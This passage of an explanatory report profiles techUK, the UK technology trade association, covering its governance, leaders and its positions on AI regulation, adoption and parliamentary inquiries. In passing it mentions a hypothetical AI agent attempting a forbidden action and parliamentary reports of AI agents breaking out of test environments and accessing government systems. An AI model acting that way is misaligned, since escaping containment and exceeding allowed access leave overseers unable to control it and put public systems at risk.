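# techUK's leaders and the people who shape its AI policy work

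## What techUK is and who has led it

techUK is the main trade association of the UK technology industry, which means that companies pay to belong to it and it represents their shared interests to government and the public. In July 2026 techUK (2026) put its membership at around 1,100. Most members are small or medium-sized firms, but some of the largest companies in computing, telecoms and defence belong too. Its staff answer government consultations on artificial intelligence, sit on official advisory groups and give evidence to select committees, the groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject and publish recommendations. They do this on the members' behalf. A techUK statement on AI is therefore an industry position, even when it goes out under one person's name.

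techUK's president and board, nearly all from member companies, meet a few times a year to set its direction. A paid chief executive and staff do the daily work. As of December 2026, the president is Sheila Flavell, chief operating officer of FDM Group, a company that trains IT workers and places them with clients. The chief executive is Julian David, who came to the job after a long career at IBM. techUK's *Our Team* lists 104 people, including Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, who is responsible for policy overall, and Sue Daley, the director of technology and innovation, whose remit includes AI.

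### Members and board

The association had about 800 members in November 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Intellect relaunches as TechUK and targets 500,000 new UK IT jobs*. By July 2025 techUK (2025) counted more than 1,000. Its claim to speak for the industry rests as much on jobs as on the number of firms. In 2015 its members provided some 700,000 jobs, about half the UK tech sector's total, according to Diversity UK's *TechUK appoints its first female President* (2015). Most of those jobs must have been at big companies. A biography of David at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy describes a membership of about the same size that included just over 500 small and medium-sized firms. Even if each of these had employed 250 people, the usual ceiling for a medium-sized firm, together they would have provided less than a fifth of the jobs.

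The rules give small firms some protection against that imbalance. Under the articles of association that techUK (2021) adopted, each full member has one vote at general meetings, whatever its size. The terms of reference from techUK (2022) allow a main board of up to 36 directors. The board selects up to 24 of them, on the advice of a nominations committee. The members elect up to ten more, and only small and medium-sized companies may put people forward for those seats. The other two directors are the chief executive and the finance director, who under the articles may attend and speak but not vote.

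Directors serve three-year terms and can serve more than one. In spring 2026, techUK held a ballot for four elected seats, and each member company could vote for up to four candidates (techUK, 2026). The candidates' companies included a one-person venture with no revenue yet and a public-sector consultancy with 112 employees. One candidate, Anthony Levy of the IT sustainability firm Circularity First, wrote that techUK continued to face a challenge in "staying equally relevant to its largest members and the smaller businesses". He joined the board that July.

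The board that techUK listed in December 2026 includes people from BT, BAE Systems, Airbus Defence and Space, Accenture, Intel, Salesforce, SAP, Samsung, HP, Adobe, Visa and the London Stock Exchange Group. It also includes directors from much smaller firms, such as the security company CyberHive and the digital health company Wellmind Health. A few of the small firms, such as AutogenAI, sell AI products directly. Visa and the London Stock Exchange Group work mainly in finance and have an interest in AI as users as well as suppliers.

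BT, SAP, Samsung, Visa and the London Stock Exchange Group have all sent their heads of government relations or public policy to techUK's board. Adobe, HP and Intel have sent the heads of their UK or regional businesses. techUK's staff therefore answer to some directors who are professional lobbyists, with their own contacts in government and their own views on what techUK should ask for.

### How members' views become a position

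Formally, the main board determines techUK's major public policy priorities, but it has little time for detail. When techUK (2026) invited nominations for the elected seats, it described the commitment as four two-hour meetings a year. In those eight hours, which must cover every subject from semiconductors to public procurement, the board can choose priorities and hold the chief executive to account, but it cannot also settle techUK's position on a particular clause of an AI bill.

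That work happens at a lower level, in techUK's programmes. *Our programmes* describes 21 of them, each with a staff team, in which members lead the working groups and help to define policy positions. For AI, the main body has been the AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee, which meets quarterly. When techUK (2024) announced the committee's 2024–2026 membership, it listed three policy roles for the committee: agreeing the AI programme's priority issues, acting as an "issue filter" that decides which questions affecting the AI industry techUK should take up, and leading responses in its field while serving as a sounding board for government. A Vodafone policy manager chaired an earlier, elected version of the committee, which acted as a sounding board for techUK's replies to government consultations.

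Questions that involve more than one programme can go to a separate forum, open to every member, which techUK's *Public Policy Group* describes as a place to "build industry consensus". So a government proposal usually goes to a committee or working group of member companies, and the staff then publish and defend the resulting text.

The terms of reference do not require a vote of the whole membership at any stage. Members have a reserve power to order the directors to do something or to stop, by a special resolution, which in company law takes three-quarters of the votes cast, but this is a clumsy way to steer AI policy. Day to day, influence goes to the companies that attend meetings. A firm with its own public affairs department can send somebody to every relevant group, while a firm of seven people has to choose. Small companies make up most of the membership, but they do not necessarily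 shape most of the positions.

Because techUK seeks consensus, its positions are also likely to be broader than those any one member would write alone. A chip maker, a bank's software supplier and a start-up selling AI tools, for example, will often want different rules.

### From Intellect to techUK

techUK's predecessor was Intellect, which two older trade bodies, the Computer Services and Software Association and the Federation of the Electronics Industry, had merged to form. Pitcher, in *New name, new outlook*, an early interview with David, dates the merger to 2003. Other evidence points to 2002. ITIF's *John Higgins*, a short biography of Intellect's former head, has him leading the association for nine years before he left in November 2011. He went to run DIGITALEUROPE, the European federation to which Intellect belonged; the news, in MLex's *Digitaleurope announcement appointment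 of new director-general* (2011), came out that September.

David became director general of Intellect in March 2012. He had spent 28 years at IBM, where his last post was vice president for the public sector in the UK, Ireland and South Africa, and had then worked as a consultant to smaller technology firms. Pitcher wrote that many people saw Intellect as "slow to react and inward facing", and part of David's brief was to examine whether it was serving the industry in the right way. He concluded that it did its existing work well but that the sector had outgrown it. Technology companies had become more numerous and varied, and Intellect had poor connections to some of them.

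The trade body relaunched as techUK on 7 November 2013, with the business secretary, Vince Cable, presiding. It wanted to act for the whole technology sector and not only for its paying members. UKTN's *Tech trade body relaunches to connect clusters across Britain* (2013) gives its target as 545,000 more jobs, while Computer Weekly's report from the same day gives more than 500,000 by 2020. techUK also planned four initiatives, none of which concerned AI: it would help 1,000 companies to export for the first time, set up a forum on the use of radio spectrum, lead work on cyber crime, and help put coding clubs into a quarter of primary schools by 2015. David also complained to Computer Weekly that companies could not make long-term investments because they never knew what the policy framework would be several years ahead.

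Some later accounts misdate these events. BusinessCloud wrote in 2022 that David took over in 2015, and The Org's *Julian David* dates the change of name from Intellect to the same year. News reports from the day of the relaunch show that both dates are wrong. The Cambridge biography agrees with those reports, dating David's appointment to March 2012 and the new name to November 2013. The biography in DIGITALEUROPE's *Executive Board* also supports the date of the name change. The confusion may have begun because a new president took office in 2015.

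David has run the association for more than fourteen years, under at least three presidents. His tenure matters for AI policy because he was in charge well before AI became a political priority.

### The presidents

At the time of the relaunch, the president was Victor Chavez, chief executive of the defence and aerospace company Thales UK. Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2013* lists him with that title, and he still held it when Thales announced his CBE in the New Year Honours of 2015. Chavez and the minister Ed Vaizey also co-chaired the Information Economy Council, a joint body of industry and government, so the presidency could come with regular access to ministers.

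Jacqueline de Rojas, then a vice president at the software company Citrix, succeeded him on 16 July 2015 and became the first woman in the post. She had been deputy president and the board's "champion for women" since the relaunch. In that role she had written a manifesto for women in technology, and on her appointment she promised to keep campaigning on the subject, according to UKTN's *UK's "most influential woman in tech" appointed techUK's first female president* (2015).

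Her work as president focused on who enters the industry and how they are trained. In 2018 she became co-chair of the Institute of Coding, a consortium of universities and companies that develops courses in digital skills. A biography from the Open University, a partner in the project, also lists her as a member of the government's Digital Economy Council and of the panel for its review of education after 18. These posts gave her a say on the supply of skilled people that AI companies depend on, but none was in AI regulation. Her parting statement in July 2022 discussed growth in the nations and regions and "inclusive technology", but not AI or its ethics.

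De Rojas became chair of the Bletchley Park Trust, which looks after the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking, in October 2024. In February 2026 she discussed the development of AI and its effects on society in "The Age of AI", a public conversation at Kellogg College, Oxford. She was giving her own views, not techUK's position, though she remains on techUK's board as President Emeritus. Kellogg College's *Ms Jacqueline de Rojas* lists her as president for eight years, but the dates of her appointment and departure make it seven.

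Flavell took over on 6 July 2022, when techUK (2022) announced that the board had elected her. She had been a director for more than six years and deputy president for one. She and the new deputy president, Nicola Hodson of Microsoft, had each presented the board with a vision for the association. In her statement, Flavell discussed her experience of building and managing a technology business. Of the four people quoted in the announcement, only Hodson mentioned AI, saying she wanted to make online safety, privacy and security one of her priorities "as AI becomes more critical".

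Flavell focuses mainly on the workforce. In 2015 she founded a programme at FDM for people returning to work after a career break, and it has since helped more than 550 of them. According to her biography on techUK's site, she also advises government committees on the shortage of digital skills. The biography has nothing specific on AI skills, although the two overlap, because a firm that cannot find people who understand its data will struggle to use AI. FDM makes its money by supplying trained staff, so it has a commercial stake in the issue. That is relevant when a president of techUK asks government to spend more on training, though it does not make Flavell wrong about the shortage.

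The president has less power than the title suggests. The board, not the 1,100 members, elects the president from among its own directors and can replace its chair at any time. The president chairs the main board's meetings, where decisions need a majority with at least nine directors taking part. The chair has a casting vote if the votes are equal, although the articles also list the chair among the officers who may speak but not vote. No rule lets a president set a policy position alone, and a separate board under the vice president of operations oversees the day-to-day running of the association.

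The president has more influence over appointments and pay. Under the 2022 terms of reference, the president sits on both the committee that vets board candidates and the one that sets senior staff pay, including David's. The previous president keeps a seat on both committees while still a director. By that rule, Flavell and de Rojas would hold two of the five seats on the pay committee. They are also both directors of FDM Group. techUK's full board must approve the chief executive's appointment.

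### The UK's sector-led approach to AI regulation

Most of what techUK's staff have said about AI since 2023 responds to the government's sector-led approach, set out in a White Paper in March 2023. Ministers chose to have existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields rather than pass a single, wide-ranging law like the European Union's AI Act, as Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* explains. The financial regulator would oversee a bank's lending model, for example, and the medicines regulator would oversee an AI medical device. All of them were to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means people can challenge a harmful decision. A central function inside government would assess risks and coordinate the regulators,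 according to AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A twelve-week consultation drew 409 written responses. On 6 February 2024 Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, announced the government's reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. But ministers also raised the possibility of binding requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. Bhatti, in *The UK’s Agile, Sector-Specific Approach to AI Regulation Is Promising*, welcomed the plan but left open whether individual regulators would stick to its pro-innovation aims or have the resources to carry it out.

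## Julian David on AI adoption and the role of regulators

Julian David came to techUK from IBM and consultancy, so his background is in business rather than AI research or law. According to techUK's *Julian David OBE*, he represents the association on the Digital Economy Council, the National Cyber Security Advisory Council and the Department for Business and Trade's Strategic Trade Advisory Group. None of these bodies is specifically about AI. He is also on the board of south London's Health Innovation Network, which tries to get new treatments and technology into everyday use in the NHS.

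That last role is close to his main argument about AI, that the UK is better at producing technology than using it. He made a version of this argument before AI dominated technology policy. At a techUK event in the Brexit years, he said technology companies needed to help firms in other sectors adopt technology and become more productive, according to Computer Weekly's *Industry and government must collaborate to drive the digital economy*. He also wanted the government to do more on infrastructure, skills and research.

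### Trust and skills in 2023

David attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments and companies discussed the risks of frontier AI. Afterwards he recorded a conversation about it with Katherine Holden, who then ran techUK's AI programme. techUK's written account, *AI Safety Summit*, welcomed the results. Twenty-eight countries had signed a declaration calling for international work on frontier risks, leading developers had agreed to a plan for testing models before and after release, and the UK was setting up an AI Safety Institute. But techUK added that the test would be whether countries with differing views made real progress. Later that month Holden (2023), in *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, urged the government to use the momentum to deliver a clear approach to AI governance in the UK.

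In an interview that autumn to mark ten years of techUK, David discussed more immediate problems than those on the agenda at Bletchley. According to Computer Weekly's *TechUK CEO Julian David on 10 years of change in UK IT*, he cited estimates that 40% or even 50% of the workforce lacked the skills they would need as AI spread. He also said a lack of public trust would be the biggest obstacle to benefiting from technology. Medical researchers need health data, for example, and people will not share it with organisations they distrust.

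David illustrated the point with a story about a techUK colleague who watched two Cambridge academics show what they could do with data taken from Facebook, and asked them whether it was ethical. David said the work became Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. He concluded that the industry had to start thinking about the ethics of its work.

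David rejected the idea that technology companies dislike regulation. He said they want "regulation that works", applied consistently over time. His example was data adequacy, the EU's formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. After Brexit, techUK had pressed Boris Johnson's government to secure that status. The example is fair but easy for industry, because those rules kept a large market open. A rule that only adds to companies' costs while protecting someone else would be a harder test of whether they like regulation.

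David also complained that the UK tends to find solutions but then take too long to apply them, as it had with smart meters, fibre broadband and 5G.

### The 2025 report on pro-growth regulation

By 2025 his case on regulation had become more specific. On 21 May techUK launched a report on "pro-growth" regulation. Regulation matters for AI because, under the sector-led approach, existing regulators decide most of what companies may do with it. According to BusinessCloud, the report covers four areas: a growth mindset shared by government and regulators; support for innovation and market dynamism; better coordination and information sharing with industry; and opportunities in key sectors, including AI, health and critical national infrastructure.

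Most of the ten recommendations concern how regulators work, not what particular rules should require. techUK wanted ministers to explain what supporting growth means in different regulatory settings, and regulators to publish growth commitments with "tangible metrics". It asked for more reviews of rules after they take effect, covering their cumulative cost as well. It also wanted regulators to set goals and work out with companies how to meet them instead of prescribing each step, a model called Outcome Based Cooperative Regulation.

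techUK also made more practical recommendations. It proposed a published grid, copied from financial services, showing what each digital regulator planned over the next 24 months, so that companies could see overlaps coming. It also proposed a map of where firms needed more sandboxes (schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision) to supplement the work of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to speed new technologies through regulation. techUK asked for help for small firms in understanding the rules, more transparent and predictable investigations, and new rules that follow international standards where appropriate.

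David argued that pro-growth regulation "isn't about deregulation; it's about doing regulation differently". He thought a good system could encourage innovation, protect the public and raise growth at the same time. Some of the proposals fit that description well, such as a calendar of forthcoming rules, which would save companies time and cost the public almost nothing.

The growth metrics are more doubtful. A regulator can count investment or new products much more easily than injuries or frauds that never happened, and techUK did not ask for matching figures on harm prevented. A regulator that has to report on growth every year may start to favour it over preventing harm.

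Regulators did not object to the premise. Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four regulators, spoke at the launch. According to DRCF's *Speech at techUK Pro-Growth Regulation Report Launch* (2025), she described their shared priorities as protecting people online while supporting innovation and growth. A working example was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that gave companies free joint advice on all four regulators' rules.

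*Time to Reset* (2026), a talk on the website of Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, takes a different view of what growth requires. It calls for the government to use the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act "with pace" to keep markets open while AI is still taking shape. The act allows the competition regulator to impose special rules on the most powerful technology companies. The talk argues that the fear of driving away investment "has it backwards", and that the loss to worry about is the funding round that never happens. Presumably this means that a start-up cannot raise money because a larger company controls its route to customers.

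This is an argument about UK policy in general, not a reply to David, and it is compatible with his claim that good regulation helps growth. It is difficult for techUK because tough enforcement against a dominant company could help some of its members at the expense of others. David's best answer is that techUK also asked for regulators with enough resources and expertise to investigate. But the two specific steps it proposed for this would do little for enforcement: more varied experience among regulators' staff and boards, and well-resourced teams for dealing with business.

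### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

David's other subject in 2025 was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published that January. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan for ministers. Its 50 recommendations covered computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in business and public services. It made AI adoption a goal in its own right, which techUK had long wanted from a government programme.

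One of its main proposals was AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps developers build AI data centres by easing planning approval and access to electricity. techUK reported that ministers had invited expressions of interest in hosting the zones by the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where David spoke on a panel about national AI plans. The zones address a shortage of places to run AI, but they don't directly help a small manufacturer that doesn't know what to use AI for.

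On 27 October 2025, at a conference on AI policy, infrastructure and skills, David discussed what the plan had achieved. According to techUK's *National AI Policy Summit 2025*, he pointed to investment in infrastructure, the creation of the zones, programmes for AI skills and literacy, and more attention to ethical and responsible use. He also discussed how hard it is to keep innovation going while dealing with regulation, the workforce and the effects on society. The achievements were reasonable things to credit after nine months, but they were mostly inputs, such as data centres and training courses, which help the wider economy only if firms use them.

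That was the theme of techUK's January 2026 conference for the plan's first anniversary. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that only 18% of UK businesses were using AI, according to techUK (2026). David opened the day by warning against complacency, since other countries were moving fast. In closing, he called adoption the next critical test and said complexity was a reason to engage seriously, not an excuse for doing nothing.

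David's tone had changed since 2023, when he focused on what the industry had got wrong and had to put right. Now he was mainly asking for pace, delivery and confidence, though he also told the conference that the sector should be clearer about AI's risks as well as its benefits. His emphasis had shifted as government policy moved from safety towards growth over the same period.

techUK's written assessment of the plan's first year was cautious. Work to help small firms adopt AI, to extend pilots nationally and to resolve regulatory uncertainty was still in progress, according to the statement on Wired-Gov. The government's own research had just found that businesses' use of AI was cautious, uneven and mostly limited to narrow, off-the-shelf tools.

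In March the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, set the aim of making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, and in June she held a summit on AI adoption. The measures announced there included a £100 million fund for BridgeAI, an existing programme to help firms use AI, and an advisory "AI Growth Lab" that would start with legal services. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) welcomed the money and called delivery "the real test".

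### The 2026 chapter on diffusion

In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) published *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*, a collection of 29 essays. David's chapter, "Closing the gap between inventing well and absorbing badly", is about diffusion, which the introduction defines as "how innovation spreads from the technological frontier into the wider economy". Each chapter represents its author's individual views, so David's is not formally a techUK position, although he signs it as chief executive.

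Others were already making David's argument. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting the UK's Tech Diffusion Ecosystem to Drive Growth* had argued a year earlier that diffusion drives prosperity as much as innovation does. David's argument also continues his 2023 complaint about smart meters and 5G. It suits many of techUK's members, because wider adoption of AI means more customers for the companies that sell it, and that is a reason to check the title's two premises.

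The first claim, that the UK is good at inventing, is fairly well supported. The country came fifth in the 2024 Global Innovation Index, according to DSIT's *Technology Adoption Review*, the government's study of why firms are slow to adopt technology.

It is harder to establish that the UK is "absorbing badly". The UK came only twelfth in the index for knowledge diffusion, according to the same review. But that part of the index counts things like high-tech exports and income from intellectual property, so it is a poor guide to whether ordinary firms, such as hauliers, use good software. The review also cites research that UK firms' use of digital technology is slightly above the average for EU countries, with large firms doing relatively better than small ones. That is disappointing given the UK's research record, but it is not bad.

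Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. techUK's analysis of the June summit puts the share of firms using at least one AI technology at 25%. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses official survey data up to 2025 and puts adoption at 24.3% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 44.4% among those with 250 or more. BCC research found that half of small and medium-sized firms were using AI in 2026, up from 35% of firms the year before (Institute for Social and Economic Research, *Major jump in tech adoption*). The software company Intuit found that 88% of the small British businesses it surveyed used AI regularly, a higher share than in the United States (Business Quarter, *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption*, 2026).

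These surveys cannot all be measuring the same thing. Intuit sells accounting software, so the businesses it surveys may well be more digital than most. Still, if even the BCC's figure is roughly right, it is hard to say that British firms are ignoring AI.

David's premise is better supported if "absorbing" means changing how a firm works, rather than just having someone who uses a chatbot. In the BCC research, 86% of firms said job roles had stayed the same. Boston Consulting Group (2026) judged business adoption too shallow and too narrow, with adoption confined to the largest and most productive firms. Other contributors to the BCC book make a similar distinction. Rob Burlison of Intuit called his chapter "Britain has adopted AI. Now it needs to go deeper", and Nisreen Ameen of the University of Reading called hers "Britain’s AI problem is not adoption. It is capability".

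Even if the gap is real, that does not prove that policy should close it, since some firms may have considered AI and correctly decided that it was not worth the trouble. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues that the UK focuses on limited measures of success because it wants to outdo other countries in AI. The institute is criticising UK industrial policy in general, but its argument also applies to the aim of becoming the G7's fastest adopter of AI, which a country could achieve without becoming more productive.

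Weak management may be one of the things holding firms back from adopting AI. Coyle and colleagues found that good management is more closely correlated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets, for instance, are more likely to use AI. Well-run firms may simply be quicker to try everything, but the correlation suggests that cheaper software alone will not be enough. OECD's *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom* similarly says that financial support is likely to work better alongside training and advice, and that firms learn a good deal from their peers and from intermediary organisations.

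This evidence only modestly supports David's link between regulation and growth. The sector plans published at the June summit listed skills, leadership, access to data and difficulty moving beyond pilots as common barriers, along with uncertainty about governance and assurance. Clearer rules would help with the uncertainty, as David has said since 2023, but they would not teach managers how to reorganise their operations. In the BCC book, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, includes regulation and the capacity to enforce it among the conditions for AI to benefit more than a few businesses and places. She and David agree that regulation can help adoption, but techUK's 2025 recommendations largely omit her emphasis on enforcement.

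The evidence better supports the AI Adoption Coalition, which David helped to launch in June 2026. It brings together techUK and seven other industry bodies, including Make UK and the accountants' institute, to share good practice, find common barriers and help the government carry out its sector plans. In techUK's *UK industries unite to accelerate AI adoption*, David said they would "speak with one voice", though Creative UK used the same announcement to insist on its own sector's voice on copyright. Trade associations are the sort of intermediary the OECD has in mind. But the coalition covers the government's eight priority sectors, which leave out most shops, restaurants and building firms, and these account for many of Britain's small businesses.

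## Antony Walker and the policy team on AI law and copyright

David makes techUK's broad case for AI adoption, and his deputy, Antony Walker, oversees what it says about legislation. Walker has been in post since July 2012, four months after David arrived, and techUK credits him with a lead role in its 2013 launch. He previously set up and ran the Broadband Stakeholder Group, which advised the government on broadband policy. He led the group's work on an industry code on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Before that he spent six years in Brussels, working for the American Chamber of Commerce and as a consultant.

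Three people under him handle AI. Kir Nuthi, the head of AI and data policy, previously ran the regulatory work of a UK advocacy group for start-ups. Samiah Anderson is head of digital regulation. Her presumably outdated biography on techUK's site still calls her head of digital economy, a title Edward Emerson now has. Daniella Bennett Remington, the policy manager for data and AI, joined the digital regulation team in February 2025 from a job monitoring Parliament. All three come from politics and public affairs rather than computing, which is normal for policy staff.

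### What techUK told Parliament in 2023

The fullest account of techUK's reasoning on AI law comes from two former techUK staff members. Neil Ross, then associate director for policy, appeared on 12 July 2023 before the Commons European Scrutiny Committee, which was asking what the UK could do differently after Brexit. Ross wanted "divergence for advantage", most obviously on data and AI, and alignment with the EU where separate rules would only obstruct trade. According to the transcript, *Regulating after Brexit* (2023), he thought the UK was right to rely on existing regulators, certainly compared with the EU's approach. He also thought the chance to apply AI in sectors with expert regulators was one of the UK's attractions for AI companies.

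Ross conceded that the regulators needed proper resources. He also said people should be able to challenge significant decisions that an AI system makes about them, and to get an explanation of how the system works. The government had asked whether to abolish the right to have an automated decision reviewed, and the industry had told it not to. Ross argued that without redress people would lose faith in the systems, and techUK's members would have fewer customers. The industry's support for this right is better evidence that technology companies can support regulation than David's example of data adequacy, because a right of review costs companies money.

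Ross was warier of strong powers over large companies. He told the same hearing that the bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act would give the competition regulator a lot of power with "relatively few safeguards". He wanted the regulator to report to Parliament every year and companies to have wider grounds for appeal.

Katherine Holden of the AI programme gave more detailed evidence on 17 October 2023 to the Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), she argued that existing regulators are well placed to see what is missing because they know the rules in their own fields and how companies there use AI. She also thought this approach would stay up to date longer than a statute. The EU was drafting its AI Act when generative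 AI took off, and had to rush to update the text.

She acknowledged that some of the UK's more than 95 regulators had not even thought about what AI meant for them. She said the regulators and the central function that was supposed to coordinate them needed more money, and she accepted tens of millions of pounds as a rough figure. Regulators also needed a common definition of high-risk AI, because a company could not work with several different ones. She said the country probably needed further measures on deepfakes before the next general election.

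techUK's members wanted the central function to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament. Holden acknowledged that putting it on a statutory footing would take parliamentary time. So in 2023 techUK was in effect asking for a small piece of AI legislation, though one that would create a coordinator, not a regulator of AI companies.

She was more cautious about giving regulators new powers, saying that many could already act against large language models. The data protection regulator, for example, had just issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. Before Parliament gave regulators more power, she wanted an in-depth central review of which risks were new and how far existing rules dealt with them.

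Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, gave evidence at both hearings. He agreed that regulation works best close to where people use a system, but told the Lords that Holden's account of regulators' powers was true of only five or six of them. Most regulators, he said, could investigate the company using an AI system but not the developer of the underlying model. The medicines regulator was an exception, but it could require a developer to make a model non-discriminatory only for use in medical devices. Nobody regulated recruitment as such, or the government's own handling of tax and benefits.

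Holden answered that the central function could look across the whole supply chain and work out which regulator should deal with a problem. This answer is weak, because coordination won't give any regulator power over a developer if none has it already.

According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the Lords committee agreed with techUK that the UK should follow its own course and fund the central teams faster. The committee went further than techUK by also calling for powers of investigation and sanction for some regulators, a legal review of liability, and mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

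Neither Ross nor Holden is on techUK's staff list for December 2026, so defending or revising their statements is now up to Walker, Nuthi and Anderson. The coordination problem has continued since they left, and in February 2026 techUK (2026) asked the medicines regulator for clearer coordination over AI in healthcare.

### The King's Speech and the cyber security bill

techUK (2026) welcomed much of the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session. It singled out powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill to suspend specific rules temporarily so that companies could run live trials. The bill would also strengthen the duty on regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive to weigh growth alongside protection. Both measures resemble requests in techUK's 2025 report on regulation. But techUK cautioned that not all such trial schemes had been useful,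 and said the growth duty would need to change regulators' culture, not just require them to write another report.

Walker welcomed the "focus on pro-growth regulation" but said the industry wanted assurance that Parliament would not dilute it. The analysis lists no AI bill, and techUK did not comment on its absence, although ministers had raised the possibility of binding requirements for frontier AI more than two years earlier. techUK would probably have complained if it had badly wanted an AI bill.

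AI entered the programme later, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation (rules made under an act) after consultation with industry.

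techUK's detailed briefing on the bill came out eight months before the amendment, but several of its points apply to it. techUK (2026) supported the bill's aims and objected to how much it left to secondary legislation. It wanted compulsory consultation on those later rules and a single portal for reporting incidents, since up to 14 regulators might otherwise deal with one company about the same service. It also wanted a narrower definition of an incident. The bill covers events "capable of" having a significant impact, and techUK noted that this could technically include any phishing email. The same difficulty will arise with AI. If an AI agent tries a forbidden action and a safeguard stops it, somebody has to decide whether that counts.

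techUK wanted a tougher bill in one respect. In February it said the government should bring its own departments into scope, and named the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) as one that provides critical services to vulnerable people. In November an attack hit the DWP, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The government then promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services. The attack is a likelier reason for that promise than techUK's recommendation.

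### The case for an AI statute

By the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees, with different concerns, had called for much more than an amendment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, mainly discussed harm from AI already in use, such as systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, or flag workers for discipline without good cause. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law as patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating regulation. It also found that large developers could pass liability on to the companies and public bodies that use their systems, even when those users were less able to prevent harm. The committee wanted a dedicated law and, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), a body to oversee the entire supply chain.

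This repeats Birtwistle's 2023 argument with three more years of examples, and techUK has never really answered it. Many of techUK's members buy AI models from bigger companies and build products on them, so a law that placed more responsibility on the original developers might suit those members.

Lord Chris Holmes, a peer who has campaigned for an AI bill, adds that the government's five principles are voluntary, so a regulator can ignore some or all of them. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) also lists unclear or non-existent routes for people to challenge AI decisions. Ross had told MPs that the industry's own sales depended on people having such routes. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker rejected the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation, and gave telecoms as an example of an industry that regulation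 had helped to grow. Walker spent years in broadband policy and is well placed to judge that comparison.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. According to techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026), the association contributed in writing and in person early in the year, when the committee was choosing its subjects for 2026. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. For example, the government has no statutory right of access to models, no power to halt a release, and no compulsory system for reporting incidents. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act.

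The committee proposed targeted legislation to deal with known risks. It suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Its reasons were partly economic. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, had damaged trust. David and Ross had both used the link between trust and adoption to argue for regulation that works.

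techUK does not appear to have responded publicly to the committee's report. Its 2023 evidence gives some idea of what it might say. Holden wanted a central review of new risks before any new powers, and a list of ten specific gaps is at least part of such a review. Sector regulators also look much less adequate for the committee's concerns than for everyday uses of AI. It is hard to see which of them would step in if a developer trained a dangerous model and used it only inside the company.

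### The government's preference for an international agreement

In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November.

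On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. He wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the proposed compact's four parts: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. He is also setting up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI.

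The argument for this order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the business committee itself accepted. An agreement that included both countries could reach developers that a British law might not. It would also spare techUK's members from following different rules in every market.

The difficulty is that the summit is not until November 2027, and the government has given no timetable for a bill after it. In a transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Burnham accepted that safeguards might have to start before the summit. The UK also does not need to wait for the G20 to make developers report incidents involving products they sell in Britain. techUK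 does not seem to have commented publicly on the compact either.

### Copyright and AI training

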